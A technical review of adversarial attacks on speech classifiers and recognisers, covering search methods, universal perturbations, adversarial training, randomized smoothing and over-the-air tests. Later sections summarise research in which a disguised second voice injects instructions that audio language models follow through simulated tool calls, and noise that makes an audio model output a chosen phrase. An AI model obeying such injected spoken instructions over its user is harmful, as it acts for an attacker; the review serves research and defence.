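A tester who stopped after FGSM would have reported that the attack failed on 91% of recordings. A failed search is weak evidence of robustness, because a better search may succeed. Testers should also report the loudness of each perturbation alongside the success rates, since louder perturbations usually succeed more often.

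If every sample of the perturbation δ is smaller than half a unit on the 16-bit scale, saving the altered recording as an ordinary WAV file rounds all the samples back to their original values. The tester therefore has to save the file, load it again and classify the reloaded version.

### Searching without the gradient

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) reported the first successful attack on a speech-command classifier in *Did you hear that?*. They used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, because they believed that there was no efficient way to calculate a gradient through the MFCC step. The algorithm starts with copies of the recording, each with random noise in some of its samples. It runs every copy through the classifier and favours those with the highest score for the attacker's chosen word. It then combines pairs of these into new copies, adds a little more random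 noise and repeats the process up to 500 times.

Alzantot and colleagues limited the noise to the eight lowest bits of each 16-bit sample, a change of at most 255 units. For a recording with a root-mean-square value of 1,500, the SNR would be at least 15 dB. They tried to turn each of 500 recordings into each of the nine other command words and succeeded in 87% of cases, with a median time of 37 seconds. When any wrong answer counted as a success, they succeeded every time. In a listening test, 23 people heard the original word in 89% of the altered recordings and the attacker's word in 0.6%.

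White noise at 15 dB also causes errors in networks like these, but it can't make them output whichever word an attacker chooses. The 87% is therefore much stronger evidence of a successful search than a high error rate alone would be. Researchers can now calculate gradients directly through the MFCC step, which solves the problem that led to the genetic algorithm, but the algorithm still has the advantage of needing only the classifier's scores.

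### One perturbation for many recordings

All these searches start over for each recording. A universal perturbation has to work on recordings that the attacker hasn't heard yet. According to *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification* (2019), effective perturbations become harder to find the more universal they have to be.

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, built a single perturbation v to spoil the transcriptions of many recordings by DeepSpeech, a system that transcribes whole sentences. They count a transcription as spoiled when the errors amount to more than half of its characters. Their program goes through 5,000 recordings one at a time. If v doesn't already spoil a recording's transcription, the program uses the gradient to find a small extra change that spoils it, adds this change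 to v, and clips v to the size limit. It repeats the whole pass until v spoils enough of the transcriptions.

The table gives results for recordings that weren't used in the search. The levels are values of D, which compares peaks, so they aren't SNRs.

| Largest sample of the perturbation | Peak level relative to the speech | Spoiled transcriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56.1% |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% |
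| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.1% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% |

They then replaced the perturbation with random noise of the same maximum size, which spoiled far fewer transcriptions. They report a 65% success rate for the universal perturbation at a size of 100 in the text, but 56% to 57% in their table. The advantage over random noise is large in either case.

Many attack studies omit this comparison with random noise, and it could be slightly stricter. Random noise spread evenly between −100 and 100 has a root-mean-square value of 58. A perturbation that a program has repeatedly clipped to that range may have many samples at or near the limits, which would give it up to 4.8 dB more power than the noise. A fairer control would have the same power as the perturbation, and a better one would also have the same spectrum. The tester can match the spectrum by randomising the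 phases of the perturbation, the same way one makes speech-shaped noise from a "seven". If this noise does about as much harm as the perturbation, the perturbation's frequencies explain the result and its exact samples don't matter much.

The perturbation for DeepSpeech also worked on a second system with a different design, though less well. It spoiled 27% of that system's transcriptions at a peak level of −38.3 dB and 63% at −29.8 dB.

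An attacker can cause an error at many places in a sentence, so these percentages don't apply to single digits. In the study of dominant classes, the universal perturbations changed 38% of the correct answers on command words.

### Filters instead of added sound

An attacker can also alter the frequencies that are already in a recording. Dettmer and colleagues represent a filter as a list h with one gain for each mel band. It starts with every gain at 1, which changes nothing, and the search updates the gain of band i with

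h_i ← clip( h_i + α · sign( Σ gradient in band i ) ).

The sum runs over all time slices because each gain must stay constant throughout the recording. The clip function keeps each gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If the spectrogram contains power values, an ε of 0.1 allows each band to change by less than half a decibel, which is less than the difference between many microphones.

The researchers tested two network designs on three data sets and trained each network five times with different random seeds. The gradient search was significantly better than random filters in five of the six combinations, including both networks on Speech Commands.

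Random search should compete better with gradient search on filters than on added sound. The filters have only 64 or 128 gains, depending on the network, and the square roots of these numbers are 8 and about 11, compared with 126 for 16,000 samples. The best of a thousand random filters might therefore come within a factor of three or four of an aimed one. Gradient search still won on Speech Commands, which shows that aiming is useful even with so few numbers to adjust.

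With an ε of 1, the search could have silenced the recording by setting every gain to zero, but it didn't reliably find this obvious solution. Because the search was imperfect, the measured accuracies are only upper limits on the networks' accuracy against the worst filter.

Filters multiply what is in the recording, so they add no hiss to the silence before and after a word, which helps an attacker go unnoticed. Dettmer and colleagues consider their filtered recordings more natural than ordinary adversarial examples and hard to notice at small values of ε, but they haven't tested this with listeners.

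### Training on the worst case

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which includes the search in the training process. For each batch of recordings, the program first searches for perturbations that mislead the network in its current state. It then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct answers despite them. In mathematical terms, it looks for the weights that minimise

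average over recordings of [ max L(x + δ, y), over all δ within the limit ].

Training this way takes a lot of computation because every adjustment of the weights requires a new search, and each step of the search needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Training therefore took up to ten times as long in the filter study. Dettmer and colleagues trained one network for each ε from 0.1 to 1.0. Even small values helped a good deal, but each network's accuracy fell once the attack exceeded the limit used in its training. Accuracy on unaltered recordings dropped slightly, and least for the networks trained with small values.

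The loss of clean accuracy can be much larger. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) gives figures for two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

| Data set and training | Clean | Small random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.2% | 85.3% | 0% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.0% | 93.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 87.2% | 47.2% |

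On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was more accurate under random noise than the adversarially trained one, but it got every image wrong under PGD. The drop from clean accuracy is more informative than accuracy under noise alone. Noise lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 1.5 points and barely changed the adversarially trained network's. This fits the finding by Ford and colleagues that training with random noise and adversarial training each increased both accuracy in noise and the distance to the nearest error. Random noise improved accuracy in noise more, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

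If a defence moves the nearest errors further away, errors in white noise should become rarer too. Some defences instead only make the gradient useless, so the usual searches fail but a better one succeeds. The defence proposed by Bhattacharya and colleagues may be one of these. It combines adversarial training with random changes to the network's weights, which they say make the gradient hard to estimate. Their method outperformed three others against FGSM, but became less effective against PGD as ε increased. A tester who sees a large improvement under PGD and none in noise has reason to try a stronger search.

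### A guarantee based on white noise

However good a search is, it can't prove that there is no harmful perturbation left to find. Randomized smoothing can, within a limited distance, and it does so with white noise. Instead of classifying a recording once, the program adds fresh noise many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that answer, and p is more than half, then no added sound shorter than

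R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. This is the formula for the nearest error again, with p in place of 1 − μ. For a flat boundary, moving the recording by a distance R towards the boundary reduces p to exactly one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no other shape of boundary allows a shorter perturbation to do this. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier as a whole, and the network inside it may still be easy to mislead when used on its own.

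Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied the method to 5,074 test recordings from Speech Commands, with 12 classes. For each recording, they used 100 noisy copies to determine the answer and another 10,000 to estimate p. To allow for error in the estimate, they used a lower limit for p that had at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. They counted a recording as certified if the answer was correct and R was greater than zero.

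The SNRs of the smoothing noise in the table follow from the published radii, which fit recordings scaled to a root-mean-square value of 1.

| σ | SNR of the smoothing noise | Certified recordings | Median R | SNR of a perturbation of length R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 52 dB | 92.25% | 0.0080 | 84.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 46 dB | 92.55% | 0.0160 | 78.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 40 dB | 92.65% | 0.0320 | 71.9 dB |
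| 0.02 | 34 dB | 92.10% | 0.0640 | 65.9 dB |

These sounds are extremely quiet. For a 16-bit recording with a root-mean-square value of 1,500, a perturbation at 84 dB has an average size of a tenth of a unit, about a third of the error caused by rounding the samples to whole numbers. At 66 dB the average size is still less than one unit.

The median radii also say very little about the network. In every row, R divided by σ is 3.2, and this is the highest value that 10,000 noisy copies can give. If all 10,000 get the same answer, the lower limit for p is the value at which such a run would happen once in a thousand times:

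p = 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.99931, and Φ⁻¹(0.99931) ≈ 3.2.

So the classifier gave the same answer for all 10,000 copies of the median recording at every noise level, and the radius reflects only the number of copies. Using 100,000 copies would raise the ceiling to about 3.8, a gain of only 1.5 dB for ten times the work. Increasing σ would help more. The share of certified recordings hardly changed when σ became eight times as large, so the network could probably have handled even more noise, and Park and colleagues stopped well before finding its limit.

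Their main concern is that audio programs alter recordings in ways that change what a certificate means. When they clipped each noisy recording to the range from −1 to 1, the share of recordings certified fell from 92.25% to 80.05%, and the difference between the clean recording and what the network received became 272 times as large as the noise. The ratio is this large because the recordings were scaled to a root-mean-square value of 1, which puts many samples outside that range. Clipping therefore changed the speech itself by roughly two thirds of its amplitude, while the noise was tiny. With eight times as much noise, the same clipping would have given a ratio of about 34. The certificate remains valid, but it applies to a classifier that includes the clipping.

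Adding the noise to the log-mel bands instead of the samples certified 91.59% of recordings at the largest σ. This guarantee applies to changes in the bands, and there is no simple way to tell which added sounds it covers.

### How far the guarantee is from an overlaid digit

If the files in the 2019 study were equally loud, the overlays had SNRs of 6 to 20 dB. The quietest overlay was 46 dB louder than the largest median certificate, or about 200 times its amplitude, and the loudest was 60 dB louder.

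More smoothing noise can't realistically close this gap. With 10,000 copies and 16,000 samples, the certified perturbation is always at least 32 dB quieter than the noise. To certify a recording against a 10% overlay, the program would have to classify all 10,000 copies correctly at a signal-to-noise ratio of −12 dB, where the noise has 16 times the power of the speech. For a 50% overlay, the ratio would have to be −26 dB. In the Swahili hearing test, the average listener missed half of the digits at −10.3 dB.

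The requirement is strict because the certificate covers every sound of that power, including the worst. An overlay without a certificate may be harmless. For overlays alone, a tester can list the candidates and find the worst case by brute force. The ten test speakers of 2019 made 4,500 recordings of digits other than "six". Laying each of them over one recording of "six" at a fixed SNR, with ten different starting times, gives 45,000 mixtures, which a small network can classify in under a minute. The recording passes at that level only if the network classifies every mixture as "six". The share of recordings that pass is the worst-case accuracy for this set of overlays, and it could be far below the average accuracy that Redden and his co-authors reported.

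## Judging what the tests say about a real attack

Redden and colleagues conclude that simple attacks like theirs "pose a significant security risk". They mention systems that accept a voice as a password and false commands to voice assistants. They also say they have developed an attack aimed at cities and transport providers, although their experiments involve neither.

A tester can learn little about an attack from a drop in accuracy without specifying who the attacker is and what that person can do. The table lists the details that a claim about an attack must include and the assumptions behind the 2019 tests.

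| What to specify | In the 2019 tests |
|---|---|
| The attacker's aim | Any wrong digit counted as a success |
| Knowledge of the model | None needed to make the noise or the overlays, but the network's confidence scores decided which ten recordings to use |
| Control over timing | Complete, because both sounds were stored files |
| Place in the signal path | After the microphone and before the MFCCs |
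| What people nearby may notice | Not tested |

The aim matters because an error that the attacker didn't choose is often of little use to them. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a system that transcribes "test sentence" as "test sentense". An attacker who wants to change a payment of 600 to 700 needs the classifier to output "seven", but for most overlaid digits the 2019 network output the overlaid digit in at most 10% of mixtures.

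An overlay needs no access to the model, which is an advantage over a gradient search. But Redden and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may be peculiar to the tutorial network. It was the only network they tested, and they describe it as neither state of the art nor commercial grade. They also say that DeepSpeech, the system Carlini and Wagner attacked, powers devices like the Amazon Echo. The Echo uses Amazon's own recogniser, so results on DeepSpeech may not apply to it.

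A bigger problem is that the tests add the overlay to a stored recording. An attacker who can add a "seven" to a stored "six" can usually replace the whole file with a clean "seven", which the network would almost certainly classify as "seven". The overlay is useful only if someone will listen to the file later and the attacker needs them to hear "six".

### What an overlay adds to a spoken command

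Someone who can play a "seven" near a microphone while the user is speaking can also play it when nobody is talking, and the 2019 network would nearly always accept it. The overlay works less often, and only while the user is speaking. A tester who claims that an overlay gives an attacker control should therefore compare its success rate with that of the same digit played alone.

An attacker could still have reason to use an overlay if the device listens only after its owner has woken it, or if the owner's speech helps hide the second voice. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this situation on 11 audio language models in *Piggybacking on Perception*. They mixed a user's spoken request with a second voice giving a different instruction, disguised in one of ten ways, and let the models respond by calling simulated tools. The attacker had no access to the models.

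On average, the models followed the injected instruction 49% of the time. They completed the user's own request 76% of the time without an attack and 25% of the time with one. The disguise made a large difference:

| Second voice | Injected instruction followed | User's request completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| In a foreign language | 72% | 17% |
| In a dialect | 56% | 28% |
| Whispered | 6% | 23% |

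The whispered voice almost never took control of the models, but it stopped them from completing most of the requests they could otherwise handle. Counting only failed requests would have made it look more harmful than the dialect. The 2019 accuracy figure has the same weakness, since it doesn't distinguish disruption from control.

An attack may have a low success rate because the model is less capable, rather than more secure. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed only 27% of the injected instructions, but it also completed only 42% of the ordinary requests. Gemini 3 Pro followed 69% of the injected instructions and completed 93% of the ordinary requests. Similarly, a digit classifier that can't recognise a quiet "seven" would resist the overlay because it failed to recognise the word, not because it was secure.

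These results don't carry over to digit overlays at 10 to 50% amplitude. Liu and colleagues raised the power of the disguised voices, reasoning that people tolerate a louder sound if they can't understand it. They used a language model to help judge the outcomes, and they warn that a simulated tool call doesn't prove a real product would carry out the same action.

Some attackers don't care what the wrong answer is. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) describes someone who uploads hateful speech to a platform that screens uploads by their transcripts, where any sufficiently bad transcript lets the speech through. This case is closer to the 2019 experiment than an attack on a voice assistant is, because the uploader controls the whole file, has as much time as needed and can check the result by listening to it.

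Disruption can also be harmful in itself where people depend on hearing or being heard. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, mention hearing aids, emergency radio and air-traffic control. An attacker in these settings could simply use loud noise, so overlaid speech is useful to them only if it does more damage than noise of the same power or is harder to notice. The 2019 results can't show whether this is the case, because the noise level is unknown.

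### From the file to the room

In a file, the mixture is y = x + g·n. In a room, the microphone picks up something closer to

y = h₁ ∗ x + g · (h₂ ∗ n_τ) + b.

Here h₁ and h₂ describe the echoes on the way to the microphone from the user and from the loudspeaker, n_τ is the added sound starting τ seconds earlier or later than planned, and b is the background noise. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of a sound, one for each path to the microphone. The loudspeaker also reproduces some frequencies poorly and distorts the sound at high volume.

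Distance makes it hard to keep an overlay quiet. Ignoring echoes, sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. If the user speaks half a metre from the microphone and the loudspeaker is four metres away, the overlaid "seven" loses 18 dB relative to the user's "six". A 10% overlay is 20 dB quieter than the "six" when the original files are equally loud. To reach the microphone at that level, the "seven" has to leave the loudspeaker only 2 dB quieter than the user is speaking, so anybody sitting next to the loudspeaker would hear an ordinary spoken digit.

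A small movement of the microphone can ruin a perturbation that depends on exact samples. At 16,000 samples per second, sound travels about 2 centimetres between samples. Moving the microphone 9 centimetres further from the loudspeaker, but no further from the user, shifts a 2,000 Hz component by half a cycle, so its peaks arrive where its troughs should be. The same movement delays an overlaid digit by a quarter of a millisecond, which hardly matters because the digit's sounds last tens of milliseconds. An overlaid digit should therefore survive playback better than an optimised perturbation of the same power.

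The attacker also doesn't know when the user will speak. Suppose the user says a half-second digit at a random moment in a five-second window, and the attacker plays another half-second digit at an independent random moment in the same window. The two overlap only about 21% of the time, and often only slightly. Playing the digit repeatedly would solve this, but people would soon notice.

Many devices then process what the microphone picks up. Automatic gain control turns quiet input up and loud input down. It changes both parts of a mixture equally, so the SNR at any moment stays the same, but a loud sound just before the user speaks can leave the gain too low for the start of the word. Noise suppression removes steady hiss, so a device that uses it may do better than a white-noise test on files suggests. But it may well leave an overlaid digit in place, because it is designed to preserve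 speech.

### The first attempts to play attacks aloud

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as any phrase they chose. They succeeded every time, with perturbations that peaked on average 31 dB below the recording's own peak. They had full access to the model and fed the files straight into it. These perturbations stopped working when other researchers put them through a real or simulated room.

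In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) accounted for echoes, noise and the limited frequency range of ordinary equipment when searching for adversarial audio. They hid three short phrases in two music clips and played the results in a meeting room, with the microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker, and over a radio. For every combination of clip and phrase, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the chosen phrase in all ten plays through each device.

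The perfect score somewhat overstates how reliably the attack works. For each combination, the researchers played about 500 intermediate versions ten times each, then reported the quietest version that never failed. A version that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 plays, so a search through hundreds of versions can easily find one that passes by luck. The experiment still shows that an attack on DeepSpeech could survive real playback.

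These perturbations were loud, with SNRs between 0.2 and 13.4 dB relative to the music. In a listening test with 25 people for each version, 32 to 56% noticed something abnormal, though nobody heard the hidden phrase. Most compared the sound to a bad connection or poor recording quality.

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues tried to make attacks on whole sentences both quiet and robust. They first hid the perturbation at frequencies where the speech would mask it. This version always produced the chosen sentence when the recognizer received the audio directly as a file, but it never worked in simulated rooms. Listeners reported noise in 23% of the altered recordings, compared with 19% of the clean ones.

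A version of the attack built to survive simulated rooms produced the exact target sentence about half the time, but listeners heard noise in 83% of those recordings, compared with 6% of clean recordings in the same test. The researchers never got these perturbations to work fully in a real room. An attack that works and goes unnoticed as an audio file may therefore still fail or be heard when played in a room.

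### Whisper, denoisers and codecs

Larger recognisers handle random noise much better than the small networks of 2019, but this robustness has given little protection against optimised noise. Olivier and Raj compared Whisper models with a conventional recogniser on clearly read sentences. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| Model | Clean | White noise at 0 dB | Optimised noise at 40 dB | Optimised noise at 35 dB |
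|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional recogniser, 165 million weights | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Whisper small, English only, 244 million | 1.9 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| Whisper large, 1,550 million | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

White noise caused about half as many errors in the small Whisper model as in the conventional one, but the gap was far smaller under optimised noise. For the largest model, optimised noise at 40 dB caused as many errors as white noise with 10,000 times its power.

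Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, found the same contrast between random and optimised noise under the same limit on each sample. At a limit of 0.005 of full scale, the word error rate of Whisper's base model was 5.5% with random noise, almost the same as on clean speech, and 76.8% with optimised noise. The error rate of another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, was 4.0% with random noise and 17.4% with optimised noise. Testing with random noise alone would have shown almost no difference between the two recognisers.

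Both studies altered files and made a new perturbation for each recording, which an attacker can't do while someone is still speaking. A universal perturbation avoids that problem because it is made in advance and reused across recordings. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) placed a 0.64-second sound before recordings of talks to make Whisper return an empty transcript. With its amplitude limited to 0.005, the sound worked on 98% of recordings for one small model and on all of them for an even smaller one. Random sounds of the same length never worked, even at full scale.

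The sound's effect depended on the model and on where in the recording it was inserted. A shorter version built for either model had no such effect on the other. Inserting the sound half a second into the recording instead of at the start cut the success rate on the larger of the two models from 98% to 8%, but at one second the rate was 67%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact effect of timing is uncertain.

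A program trained to remove noise does not necessarily remove an attack, because the program can be attacked too. Schwarzer and colleagues hid noise under the speech and made all four denoisers they attacked produce gibberish, though one did so less reliably. In a test of the other three with 15 audio and multimedia researchers, the attacked input remained reasonably intelligible, but almost nobody could understand the output. In an ABX test, the participants were right 59% of the time, which corresponds to hearing the difference in about 18% of trials.

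The attacks took about an hour of computing per recording and required full access to the denoiser. They worked in simulated rooms only after the researchers allowed louder perturbations, which added a slight crackle. Perturbations meant to work on many recordings did little damage, and perturbations built for one denoiser design failed on another. The simulations included echoes but left out loudspeaker distortion, gain control and compression, any of which might weaken the attack.

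A codec compresses sound and then reconstructs an approximation of it, which can destroy a finely adjusted perturbation. Prescott and colleagues passed attacked recordings through several codecs before transcription. At a limit of 0.001, Whisper's word error rate fell from 38.5% without a codec to 19.6% with MP3 and 8.9% with the best neural codec.

The attacker in that test didn't know about the codec. When the researchers included the codec in the search in the usual simplified way, the neural codecs still seemed to work very well, with error rates of about 7% at a limit of 0.005. A search that modelled the codec's compression more accurately caused many more errors and largely removed the advantage of moderate compression, so the earlier success was partly due to a weak search.

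### Over-the-air tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) played optimised noise from a laptop and recorded it with an iPhone. They gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, and counted how often it output a chosen phrase. Noise optimised only for files never produced the phrase, while noise prepared for the distortions of playback produced it up to 100% of the time.

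That 100% comes from ten runs of the model, so it mostly measures how consistently the model answers, not how well the attack works in different rooms. The researchers had full access to the model and don't report the distance between the devices. They also acknowledge that the test left out real wake-word detection and any password check before a payment.

Ordinary processing stopped the recorded attack in several cases. Its success rate fell to zero after compression with a neural codec, a 20% change in sampling rate, or the strongest noise reduction, but stayed at 100% with noise reduction set to 75%. Sadasivan and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about these steps could design an attack that withstands them.

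*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a word error rate of 7.45% for clean speech played through a loudspeaker and recorded by smartphones, and 78.23% for adversarial speech played the same way. Playback alone therefore explains few of the errors. But the loudspeaker played each altered sentence as a single recording, so nobody had to time a perturbation to match a live speaker.

Test conditions often favour the attacker in other ways. The recordings for *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) come from a soundproof studio, with the loudspeaker 0.3 metres from the microphone. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) tests in more realistic settings, outdoors and in a car, but turns off all the audio processing that the phone's recording app lets the user disable. A voice assistant might well use that processing. Attackers also still face the problem that people can typically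 hear attacks designed for playback, as *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) notes.

The most relevant results for overlaid digits come from Liu and colleagues, who also played second voices in real rooms. Success generally fell with distance, most sharply for ultrasonic attacks and less for audible voices that users might not understand. Some foreign-language attacks succeeded at distances between 2 and 5 metres. Selected attacks also worked on a commercial smartphone with a built-in AI agent. An attack with a second voice is therefore plausible, but it depends on a system that follows spoken instructions, and the 2019 digit classifier only chooses among ten labels.

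Their defence separates the mixture into two voices, checks whether they belong to the same person and transcribes the quieter one. It blocks the request if the second voice belongs to someone else and says something meaningful. This cut the average success rate of the injected instructions from 49% to 14%. The defence also wrongly blocked 14% of harmless requests with cafeteria noise and 35% with office-meeting noise, compared with at most 1.5% with noise from a station, a bus, a park or street traffic. These errors were most common where overlapping speech is normal, which is also where an attacker's voice would attract least attention.

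### What a fall in accuracy supports

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't support | A test that would support more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls in white noise at a known SNR | The classifier is unreliable at that noise level | A claim about the most harmful sound of the same power | An optimised perturbation and random noise at equal power on the same recordings |
| Accuracy falls when a second digit is added | The classifier often fails to name the base digit | A claim that the attacker can choose the answer | Answers counted separately for each pair of digits, compared with the second digit played alone |
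| One network makes these errors | That network has a weakness | A claim about commercial voice assistants | The same mixtures on several independently trained networks and, with permission, a commercial system |
| The errors occur in edited files | Someone who can edit the recording can cause errors | A claim that the attack works in a room | Playback during live speech, at several distances and unplanned start times, with normal device processing and a clean playback control |
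| The experimenters find the overlay hard to hear | A reason to run a listening test | A claim that people won't notice it | Listeners who didn't make the mixtures, at the loudness and positions used for playback |
| A network trained on clean speech fails on altered test files | The trained network is open to evasion | A claim about data poisoning | Retraining with altered recordings and testing on clean speech |
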